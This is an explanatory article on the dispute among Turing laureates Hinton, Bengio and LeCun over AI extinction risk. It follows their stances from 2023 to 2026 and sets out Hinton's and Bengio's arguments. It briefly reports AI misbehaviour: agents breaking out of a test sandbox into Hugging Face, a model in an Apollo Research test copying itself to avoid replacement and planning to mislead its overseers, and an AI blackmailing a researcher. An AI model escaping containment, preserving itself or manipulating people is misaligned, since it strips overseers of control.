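# The split among deep learning's Turing Award laureates over AI extinction risk

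## Who are the three laureates, and how did they come to disagree in public?

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 A.M. Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). They argued on the same side for most of their careers, but since 2023 they have disagreed in public about whether AI could end humanity. Hinton and Bengio warn that it could, while LeCun says that the idea is science fiction and that the warnings do damage.

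The Association for Computing Machinery, the professional society that gives the prize, announced it on 27 March 2019, so some journalists date it to that year. ACM (2019) credited the three with the conceptual and engineering advances that made deep neural networks central to computing. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. "Deep" means that there are many layers. GeekWire explained when the award was announced that Hinton had championed since the early 1980s a kind of machine learning in which nobody tells the computer explicitly how to solve a problem. Engineers show the network examples, measure how wrong its output is, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, repeating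 this many times until the network does the task. Much of the later quarrel goes back to the fact that engineers know exactly how they trained the network but cannot simply read what it has learned from its billions of weights.

In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed how useful backpropagation could be. Backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each weight in a network. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which slide the same small pattern detector across a whole image, and used them to read handwritten digits. In the early 2000s Bengio's group showed that a network could learn to predict the next word in a sentence by turning words into lists of numbers. Their model was an ancestor of today's chatbots. The three laureates knew one another well. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group in Toronto and later a colleague of Bengio's at Bell Labs. In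 Facebook's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), LeCun recalled meeting the other two more than thirty years earlier. Hinton alone among the three also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

### The terms of the dispute

The systems at issue are mostly large language models (LLMs), neural networks that engineers train to predict text and then tune to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. An LLM that takes a series of actions by itself, such as writing and running code, is called an agent. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. All three laureates expect machines to outdo people eventually, but they disagree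 about when that will happen and what will follow.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Some writers also include a permanent loss of human control, and "existential" risk usually covers both. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. This could happen without anyone dying, at least at first, so a person can consistently give a high probability for loss of control and a lower one for extinction. A p(doom) is a person's stated probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. People usually give theirs without a date or a definition, which makes the numbers hard to compare. Hinton's best-known figure, 10% to 20%, is more specific than most. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report by 凤凰网 on an interview he gave to *The Guardian*, describes it as his estimate of the chance of human extinction within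 the next few decades.

An instrumental subgoal is an aim, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, that helps with almost any other goal. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes Hinton's favourite illustration of how things could go wrong, in which an AI is given the task of cutting carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. Hinton adds that a really smart one would work out that nobody meant this, so more intelligence may correct the misreading. But he also worries that the system will act to protect its own survival, because it cannot cut carbon dioxide while switched off. This instrumental subgoal can arise even if the system understands its task correctly.

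### Where each man stood in late 2026

Hinton believes that superintelligence is closer than he ever thought and that nobody knows how to make sure it stays under control. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he repeated this in Toronto in November. Bengio believes that today's systems are already good enough at hacking and persuasion to do serious harm to human interests, and that the companies' attempts to fix this may be hiding the problem, according to 董 in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗*, a Chinese article that draws on CNBC. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and that the recent incidents came from bad engineering.

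Between 2023 and 2025 at least two of the three took a public stand on each of the following, among other texts and motions.

| Date | Occasion | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| 22 June 2023 | Munk Debate | Took no part | Argued that AI is an existential threat | Argued that it is not |
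| August–September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Supported | Supported | Opposed |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |

The first row is the odd one. In March 2023 an outsider going by signatures alone would have put Hinton with LeCun.

### Before 2023

None of the three was publicly known for predicting catastrophe. According to Field, Hinton told the Toronto audience in 2026 that for his whole career he and his peers had assumed that networks more intelligent than humans would be a good thing. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026) summarises a BBC interview in which he recalled having once thought the danger was thirty to fifty years away. He did have ethical objections to some uses of AI. The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023) reports that he objected when Google, where he then worked, took on work for the US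 military in 2018, but that he did not join the public protests or add his name to a letter signed by more than 4,000 colleagues.

Bengio had been the more outspoken of the two, but about more immediate risks. An Associated Press report of May 2023, which Fortune carried, lists upheaval in the job market, automated weapons and biased data sets as the concerns he had been raising for years, and does not include human extinction among them.

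By 2019 LeCun had already taken the position he still defends. That year he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate, and that people who fear an AI takeover are confusing the two. His view has changed the least of the three, and the other two moved away from him. The break was also quick. According to VentureBeat, LeCun and Hinton had both given it interviews about a year before the quarrel of autumn 2023, in which they pushed back against Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, and others who thought the method had reached its limits.

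### The pause letter and Hinton's resignation

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, in mid-March 2023. Soon afterwards the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a pause that was public and verifiable. If the laboratories would not agree to this quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by his institute, Mila. The gap between the dates would make sense if the text was dated 22 March and made public on 29 March.

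The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. The signatories asked whether people should automate away jobs, build minds that might replace humans, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood the world with propaganda. Bengio therefore committed himself to less by signing than it may seem in hindsight. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, however, he explained that progress had sped up unexpectedly, that his opinion had changed, and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year before.

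LeCun did not sign, and said publicly that he disagreed with the premise. Hinton did not sign either, because, he said, he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left his job. His views were close to those of the signatories. Fortune (2023) quoted an interview in which he said that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

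On Monday 1 May 2023, Hinton confirmed that he had left Google the week before, CNN reported. Many people took his resignation as a protest against the company, and he corrected them the same day. In a post reprinted by MyJoyOnline, he said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and added that "Google has acted very responsibly". He did not allege misconduct or claim to have seen anything secret.

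Two days later Hinton told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, by video, that humanity's survival is under threat when smart things can outsmart us, and that he was not sure there was a solution. The same day, Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. But according to Fortune, Bengio's main concern was that people might use the new chatbots to destabilise democracies, mount cyberattacks and spread disinformation. Hinton was already talking mostly about what the machines might do by themselves. Both called the dangers serious, and their difference in emphasis drew little notice.

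### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. Hinton's name comes first and Bengio's second in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.

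LeCun did not sign the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the three Turing Award winners who had signed: Hinton, Bengio and Martin Hellman, a pioneer of cryptography. LeCun would almost certainly have been listed with them if he had signed. The release also noted that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed, but no leaders from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist.

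People with very different views could sign the sentence because it is short, gives no probability, date or mechanism, and calls for no policy beyond attention. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it honestly, and so could someone who put it at 50%. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures do show that by the end of May 2023 both considered human extinction from AI a real possibility, worth ranking with nuclear war.

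Two weeks later, at a press event in Paris on 13 June, LeCun called the notion that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He granted in the same talk that there was "no question" that machines would one day outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away and trusted the experts to keep such machines safe.

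### The Munk Debate

The two sides debated in public in Toronto on 22 June 2023. At the Munk Debates, the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains votes wins, even if it is still in the minority. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, as speakers for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, as speakers against it. Hinton did not take part.

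Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed; afterwards, 64% agreed and 36% disagreed. Under the rules, this three-point swing gave LeCun and Mitchell the win, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records it as a victory for their side. A larger swing, to 61% against 39%, also circulates. It comes from the video of the event, as reported in von Wendt's LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Von Wendt says he favoured Bengio's side, and a reader added the organisers' final count in the comments.

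The result is not very reliable. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers held the second vote by email, and nobody outside knows how many people replied. If those who replied differed a little from those who had voted in the hall, that alone could explain the three-point shift. At the start, 92% had said they were open to changing their minds, but few seem to have done so. Both camps can cite the debate in their favour, since one gained ground and the other kept nearly two-thirds of the vote.

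In the debate, Mitchell doubted that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future. By von Wendt's account, LeCun accepted that it would come, though important elements were still missing, and he put the chance of it destroying humanity about as low as that of an asteroid doing so. LeCun was therefore closer to Bengio on the future of the technology than to Mitchell, his own debate partner. Bengio commented on the post to correct a common confusion between the chance of superhuman AI and the chance of catastrophe. The post said he gave a 10% to 50% chance of existential catastrophe, but he wrote that this range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

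### Autumn 2023: the argument moves to X

In late October, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other academics and experts published a paper on how to govern AI. They proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Within days the laureates were answering one another on X (formerly Twitter) over a remark by Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group and sided with LeCun. Ng had told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some of AI's risks to bring on strict regulation and shut out competitors.

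Hinton replied that he had left Google precisely so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, which did not fit the story of a corporate plot. LeCun, arguing the other side, remarked that at least one big company, meaning Meta, was releasing its AI models openly and "not lying about AI existential risk", according to VentureBeat. He then softened the charge, writing that "lying" was a bigger word than he would use because he thought some of the technology leaders were genuinely worried. But he thought they were wrong, that they exaggerated, and that a sense of superiority let them believe that they could be trusted with the technology and the public could not.

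That exchange raised a second disagreement, over who benefits from the fear of extinction. If that fear leads to strict licensing, a few large companies may end up controlling AI, which LeCun regards as a danger in itself. This concern, even if correct, doesn't make extinction any less likely, but it helps explain why the dispute became heated, since LeCun thought the warnings could do harm.

The friendships survived the disagreement. That same autumn LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio and wrote that "people can disagree about important things but still be good friends". Ng posted one of himself at a party for Hinton's retirement from Google.

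### From SB 1047 to the superintelligence statement

In 2024 the laureates took opposing sides on SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut the models down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply. The bill was meant to prevent disasters such as AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons or on power grids. Hinton and Bengio wrote to the state's leaders in August to support it, together with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. LeCun campaigned against it on X, arguing that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave research and development alone. He was especially worried about the bill's effect on open-source models. Meta also opposed the bill. The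 legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The three laureates' positions on SB 1047 matched their views on extinction risk, but a person's position on the bill is weaker evidence of those views than it seems. Someone could consider extinction a real possibility and still oppose the bill as badly drafted, or find the idea of extinction absurd and still support the bill because they want safety plans against cyberattacks.

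The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, although the institute's own list of open letters dates it to 22 September. The statement went much further than the pause letter, which had asked for only six months. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no end date, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio both signed; LeCun did not. Hinton had chosen not to sign the pause letter while he worked at Google.

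A month later LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company. The company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris and builds world models, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). A world model is a learned internal model that predicts how the environment will change, including after the system's own actions. LeCun has long argued that machines need one to reach human-level intelligence. He was no less critical of the extinction warnings after leaving Meta.

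### September to November 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, acting together, broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to share AI models. Hinton and LeCun have both since cited the incident to support opposing views.

The argument intensified again on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 24 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) mentioned it two days later. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that several well-known researchers backed him, including Paul Christiano, who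 helped invent the standard method of tuning chatbots on human ratings. Christiano spoke of irreversible loss of control, a different claim from Coxon's.

Bengio responded on 9 September that people should take warnings from scientists inside the laboratories seriously, because these scientists often see a risk months before the public gets the model. Two days later he pointed out in a blog post that AI systems could now plan over days or weeks, and warned that matters would get much worse if that ability kept growing. 董 reports both statements.

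Hinton spoke to the BBC programme *Newsnight*, also on 9 September. He declined to dismiss Coxon's warning and said his own estimate of the time left had shrunk to perhaps ten years or less, 凤凰网 reports. On 16 September he privately briefed US senators, then told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. By then, several leading laboratories had backed calls to slow down. According to Ma, Hinton considered this better than nothing but not good enough, and he asked for independent evaluators to test the models.

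In his rebuttal, published on 1 October, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the rogue agents. He told Forlini that they had done what their makers asked and that the "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to hold them, were leaky and badly designed. He called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "deluded", and said talk of AI killing everyone was destructive for the public and terrible marketing for the industry. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that AI taking over the world belongs in science fiction, that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and that he opposed slowing AI development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean).

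Hinton was meanwhile answering another critic, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Huang had said in September that he loved Hinton but hated his predictions, and that the extinction figure had no scientific basis. According to 凤凰网, Hinton replied in the *Guardian* interview that Huang and those who agreed with him were wrong. He said he was not making a prediction, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen. In these reports, Hinton and LeCun each directed their sharpest words at a company executive who shares the other's view of the risk.

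In the second week of November, Hinton spoke in Toronto at the lecture series named after him. He handed over to Christiano, who said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. According to Field's report, Hinton said that being intelligent is very different from wanting what humans want, and that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

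## Why does Hinton think AI could end humanity?

Hinton thinks digital networks learn in a better way than brains do and will therefore become much more intelligent than people. That idea changed his mind in early 2023. He combines it with the argument that a much more intelligent system, pursuing whatever goals people gave it, would find good reasons to take control. Other writers had made that argument for years before he took it up.

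### An attempt to save electricity

For most of his career, Hinton assumed that the brain worked better than computers and that computers would improve as engineers made them more like it. TIME (2023) describes a "slow eureka moment" in February 2023, when he came to think that digital systems might already be better than the brain, just smaller. By May he had told an interviewer "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

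Hinton's change of view came out of his research at Google. In an interview reproduced in the online notes *Geoffrey Hinton*, he recalls that while trying to design analog language models that would use much less power, he began to see how much a model gains from being digital.

A digital chip represents everything as exact ones and zeros. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but any two chips that run the same program with the same weights will do the same thing. An analog chip would do arithmetic directly with physical quantities such as voltages, using very little power. No two analog chips would behave quite alike, so each would have to learn weights that suit its own quirks, and those weights would be useless on any other chip. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls this "mortal" computation, because the knowledge dies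 with the hardware. Brains are mortal in this sense, but a digital network is immortal because engineers can store its weights and run them on a different machine years later.

He had described the idea in a late 2022 paper on what he called the Forward-Forward algorithm. Backpropagation works backwards from the error and needs to know exactly what each unit did on the way forward, which nobody knows for a chip with irregular components. Hinton's substitute runs the network forward twice, once on real data and once on fake data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the fake. A mortal computer could learn this way. Hinton had wanted to build something more like a brain, but by autumn 2023 he was writing that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

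### How identical copies share what they learn

Two copies of a network might start with a certain weight at 0.50. One copy trains on chemistry papers, and the training procedure finds that raising the weight by 0.04 would reduce its errors. The other trains on French novels, and the procedure finds that lowering the weight by 0.01 would help. Both copies then apply the average of the two changes, +0.015, which brings the weight to 0.515. The same thing happens to all the other weights, so the copies are identical again and each has learned something from the other's text.

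In general, if N copies start with the same weights w, and the data seen by copy number i call for a change Δᵢ, every copy moves to

w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / N, where n = N.

For one small training step, this is the same change a single network would make after training on all N batches of data. A company can therefore use thousands of machines to process different data at the same time and end up with one network that has learned from all of it.

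People can't do this, because no connection in one person's brain has an exact counterpart in another's. A teacher has to produce sentences, and the student's brain has to adjust until it would produce similar ones. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

He likes to put numbers on the difference. Lecture notes published under the title *Hinton* record his estimate that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. In a 2026 podcast, which CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* transcribes, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average their changes. The comparison works out as follows:

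- One update carries 10¹² bits and one sentence 10² bits, so the update is as large as 10¹⁰, or ten billion, sentences.
- Someone who spoke a sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 1,600 years to say that many.
- A data-centre link that carries 100 billion bits a second would send the update in ten seconds.

This assumes one bit per weight. At 16 bits per weight, the update would be sixteen times larger.

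The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. A trillion bits is the size of the whole update, much of which may be redundant, and a sentence can convey a conclusion that took someone years to reach. But these objections don't close the gap. Even if 99.9% of the update were redundant, the rest would still amount to ten million sentences.

Hinton's second piece of evidence seems weaker. On the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2023, in an exchange that Digital Scholarship reprints, he pointed out that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more. He took this to suggest that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. But much of the brain's wiring is for seeing, moving and running a body, and chatbots may know more mainly because they are trained on more text than anyone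 could read in many lifetimes. If so, their training method is good at absorbing huge amounts of text without being better than the brain at learning from any given page.

Hinton has a strong case that digital systems can accumulate more knowledge than any person. Knowledge is not the same as intelligence, though, and he hedged the step from one to the other in 2023, writing that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

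### From intelligence to control

In Hinton's carbon dioxide example, an AI might get rid of people to complete a harmless task. In the interview that Ma reports, he says more broadly that even a "very benevolent" superintelligence would push people aside when its mission required it, and that a system much smarter than people would often take control simply "because that's the way to get stuff done". More intelligence might make people safer if the system's priority were their well-being, but he says its priority at present is to achieve whatever goal it has. He also worries that someone like Vladimir Putin could give it a malicious goal.

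Hinton usually starts with persuasion when he explains how a machine could do this. He told *60 Minutes* that AI systems would manipulate people into not switching them off, having learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli, as Fortune (2023) reported. He also expected systems to write code that modifies themselves. In September 2026 he told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that an AI could cause devastation without acting in the physical world, because it could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people". He also mentioned cyberattacks, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026), and 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) adds deadly viruses designed by AI.

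There is some evidence that AI systems do form these subgoals. The lecture notes describe a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that checks models for deception. A model learned that it was about to be replaced, copied itself to another server, and reasoned in writing that the best approach was "to be vague and redirect their attention". The test shows that a system can try to preserve itself without being asked to. But Apollo had staged the situation, including the news of the replacement, so the test provides little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Ma also mentions cases in which an AI tried to blackmail a researcher who threatened its task, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

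Hinton now believes that AI systems are already conscious, but he rarely stresses this because it "puts people off from the other safety messages", as he says in remarks collected by CEOInterviews. His argument that AI could end humanity doesn't depend on consciousness, because a system without inner experience could still work out that it can't finish a task while switched off.

### Why would it want to remove people?

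The weakest step in Hinton's argument is that AI might want to take control, and the digital-versus-biological argument does nothing to support it. Averaging weight changes lets a network learn more but doesn't give it goals. Hinton wrote in 2023 that digital intelligences should be less susceptible to religion and wars, partly because they did not evolve. He concluded that the most urgent research question in AI was how to ensure that they never want to take control. A motive would have to come from the goals that companies and users give their agents, or from something that training instils by accident.

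There is a fairly good case that an AI system with goals would seek control, since control helps with almost any task. But it could take control without killing anyone, and it would then have less to fear from people. At a University of Toronto event in 2023, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel suggested that an AI might find people interesting and take their side (Sorensen, 2023, *Geoffrey Hinton talks “responsible AI” at a packed Convocation Hall event*). Both this and the hostile version are only possibilities. To kill everyone, a system would need a further reason, such as people standing in the way of something it is building or fighting to get control back.

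Hinton's argument has a similar gap about what an AI would be able to do. Persuasion might be enough to gain power, because the people the AI wins over can do the physical work. It is much less useful for causing extinction, because the AI needs those same people to run power stations and chip factories. A system that killed them before it had robots to replace them would soon shut down too. The argument therefore supports a serious risk of losing control of AI better than a serious risk of extinction, at least in the near term.

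Hinton usually answers doubts of this kind with an analogy. He compares humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless he can be very sure that it won't want to kill him when it grows up. On the same 2026 podcast he asked for one case of a smarter thing controlled by a dumber one, and the newsletter post *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* later opened with that challenge. The analogies put the burden of proof on the people building the systems, which seems reasonable given the stakes. They are weaker as evidence about motives, because tigers and people evolved drives that served their ancestors, while an AI gets its drives from its training.

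### Mothers and babies

Hinton's one example of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one is a baby, whose crying its mother can't ignore. In August 2025 he proposed that developers try to build something like maternal care into AI. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025). People would be safe because the AI cared about them, even though they could not stay in charge by being stronger or smarter than it. An AI that cared about people would not want to change itself so that it stopped caring.

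Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, told CNN that this was the wrong framing. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and a baby has very little agency. LeCun was surprisingly receptive, describing the idea as a simplified version of what he had been saying for years, that engineers should build fixed objectives and guardrails into the machine.

Nobody knows how to build maternal care into an AI. Evolution produced it over millions of years, while developers have only training methods whose results they can't read from the model's weights. A model might learn to talk like a caring mother without being one. Even if the plan worked, people would have given up the final say, since mothers constantly overrule their babies. Hinton seems willing to accept that. By 2026 he was more optimistic than a year or two earlier that designers could make systems that "care about us",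 according to CEOInterviews.

### What his probabilities refer to

Hinton's best-known figure has hardly moved since 2023, but the outcome and the period attached to it have changed.

| Date | Occasion | Figure | Chance of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | After leaving Google | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences | None given |
| June 2024 | Question session at METR | Over 50% by his own impression; 10–20% overall | Existential catastrophe | None given |
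| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4's *Today* | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| 2025 | CBS interview | 10–20% | AI taking over | None given |
| September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | Human extinction | Ten years |
| October 2026 | *The Guardian* | 10–20% | Human extinction | Coming decades |

In a 2024 session at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Hinton said his own impression was that the risk exceeded 50%, but he lowered his estimate to 10–20% to account for the people who disagreed with him. Because the famous 10–20% figure already includes other people's views, anyone who averages it with LeCun's near-zero estimate is probably counting the sceptics twice.

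Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat* reports the 10–20% figure Hinton gave on *Today* as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. When a fellow guest, the former chancellor Sajid Javid, remarked that Hinton's estimate was going up, Hinton replied that, if anything, it was, 凤凰网 reports. A few months later, in the CBS interview covered in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gave the same 10–20% as the chance that AI systems "will take over". Both estimates can be right only if nearly every takeover ends in extinction, which he has not shown. In that interview, Hinton called the number a "wild guess" and said he was confident only that the chance of a takeover was very likely above 1% and below 99%.

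His time frame has changed much more clearly. He once assumed 30 to 50 years, later estimated 10 to 20, and then said ten or less on *Newsnight*. A 10–20% chance spread evenly over 30 years comes to about 0.35–0.74% a year, while a 10% chance over ten years comes to about 1.05% a year. Taken literally, these figures mean the yearly risk rose by a factor of between 1.4 and 3, although the overall probability he gave stayed the same. He did not explain on the programme why the time frame had shortened so much. A month later, according to 凤凰网, he pointed to AI systems improving themselves faster than anyone had imagined.

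On *Newsnight*, presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. That estimate originally came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing on X that he personally thought the chance was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon's resignation post. The passages of that post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) give no percentage.

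Several reports got details of this estimate wrong. 凤凰网 credits it to Coxon, and KEYT, a Californian television station, says Hubinger put the chance *under* 10%. The News International correctly credits Hubinger but says Hinton endorsed "over 10%", although it quotes him as saying "a 10% chance". Hubinger had also called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), and was worried about what might come next. Hinton was judging Hubinger's number and found it plausible, so his answer and Hubinger's post are not independent estimates. Hinton added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, though he thought it silly to say 1%.

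### The exchange with Jensen Huang

Huang attacked the figure two weeks later on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as reported by Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*. He called the doomsayers' track record horrible and argued that such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college because they expect AI to take the jobs they would train for.

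On the first point Hinton largely agrees with Huang. He had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a precise probability. In his reply he said that nobody can assess this risk scientifically, since people have never been in this situation, and that everyone is going by intuition. That includes Huang, whose estimate of zero is no more scientific. Hinton added that people's intuitions tend to line up with their financial interests, according to 凤凰网. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it.

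Hinton says he gives the number to tell people that the risk is serious. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he compares it to a bus that people would not board if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. On his track record, he pointed out that people used to dismiss the idea of rogue agents communicating among themselves as fantasy, "and it's all happened". He is right about that, but the agents did not take over, and he also made a well-known wrong prediction about radiologists.

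The bus comparison holds up even if the figure is much too high, since few people would board at a 1% risk either. It fits less well with what Hinton wants done. He told *The Atlantic* that regulation should work like a steering wheel, not like brakes, which assumes that people are already on the bus. Yet he also signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, whose proposed ban would act as a brake. On the day the *Guardian* interview appeared, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for something more modest, an international body that would set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and record containment failures.

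## Why did Bengio conclude that the risk is serious?

Bengio argues that nobody can currently rule out that AI will wipe out humanity, and that extinction can't be undone, so anyone who wants to build AI that might do so should have to show that it is safe. He doesn't try to show that extinction is likely, and his argument doesn't depend on Hinton being right about digital minds.

Bengio set out his reasoning at length in two pieces. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is an imagined dialogue in which a sceptic puts 22 questions to a worried researcher. He wrote it partly for himself, explaining, "I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". A year later, after several debates with LeCun, he went through the objections again in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024).

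### Four guesses and a formula

The FAQ begins with a poll. Bengio asks readers how likely they think four statements are, assuming that society makes no relevant changes to its rules:

- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: Given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: Given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong drive to preserve itself.
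- D: Given A and either B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. A fairly sceptical reader might give 30% to A, 50% to B, 20% to C and 90% to D. The bracket then comes to 60% and the risk to 0.3 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.9), or 1.8%. That figure covers more than extinction, because Bengio also counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as a catastrophe.

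B is probably higher than 50%. One person among billions is enough, and by 2023 somebody had already set up Chaos-GPT, an agent instructed, as a joke, to destroy humanity. If B is nearly certain, the bracket is close to 1, C hardly matters and the risk rises to 3%. A reader can reach a negligible number only by being very sure either that superhuman AI is far off or that the defences will hold. The poll also avoids the weakest step in Hinton's argument, which is why an AI would want to take control, because somebody could ask it to.

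Bengio tells readers who are unsure of their four numbers to average over the possibilities. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the defences are 99% reliable, but sees a 20% chance that they are only 50% reliable. The average chance of failure is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%, more than ten times the figure this person considers most likely. Doubt about one's own reasoning can raise the estimated risk this much. Bengio also distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". If a scenario is broadly plausible and only the details are unclear, he thinks people should work on the details rather than dismiss the scenario.

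Bengio doesn't give his own probability of extinction in the FAQ or the 2024 essay. His firmest estimate in the FAQ is about timing. He was 95% confident that superhuman intelligence was 5 to 20 years away, having earlier thought it was 20 to 100. As he pointed out at the time, the range of 10% to 50% that circulated after the Munk Debate wasn't his estimate of catastrophe.

### Who has to prove what

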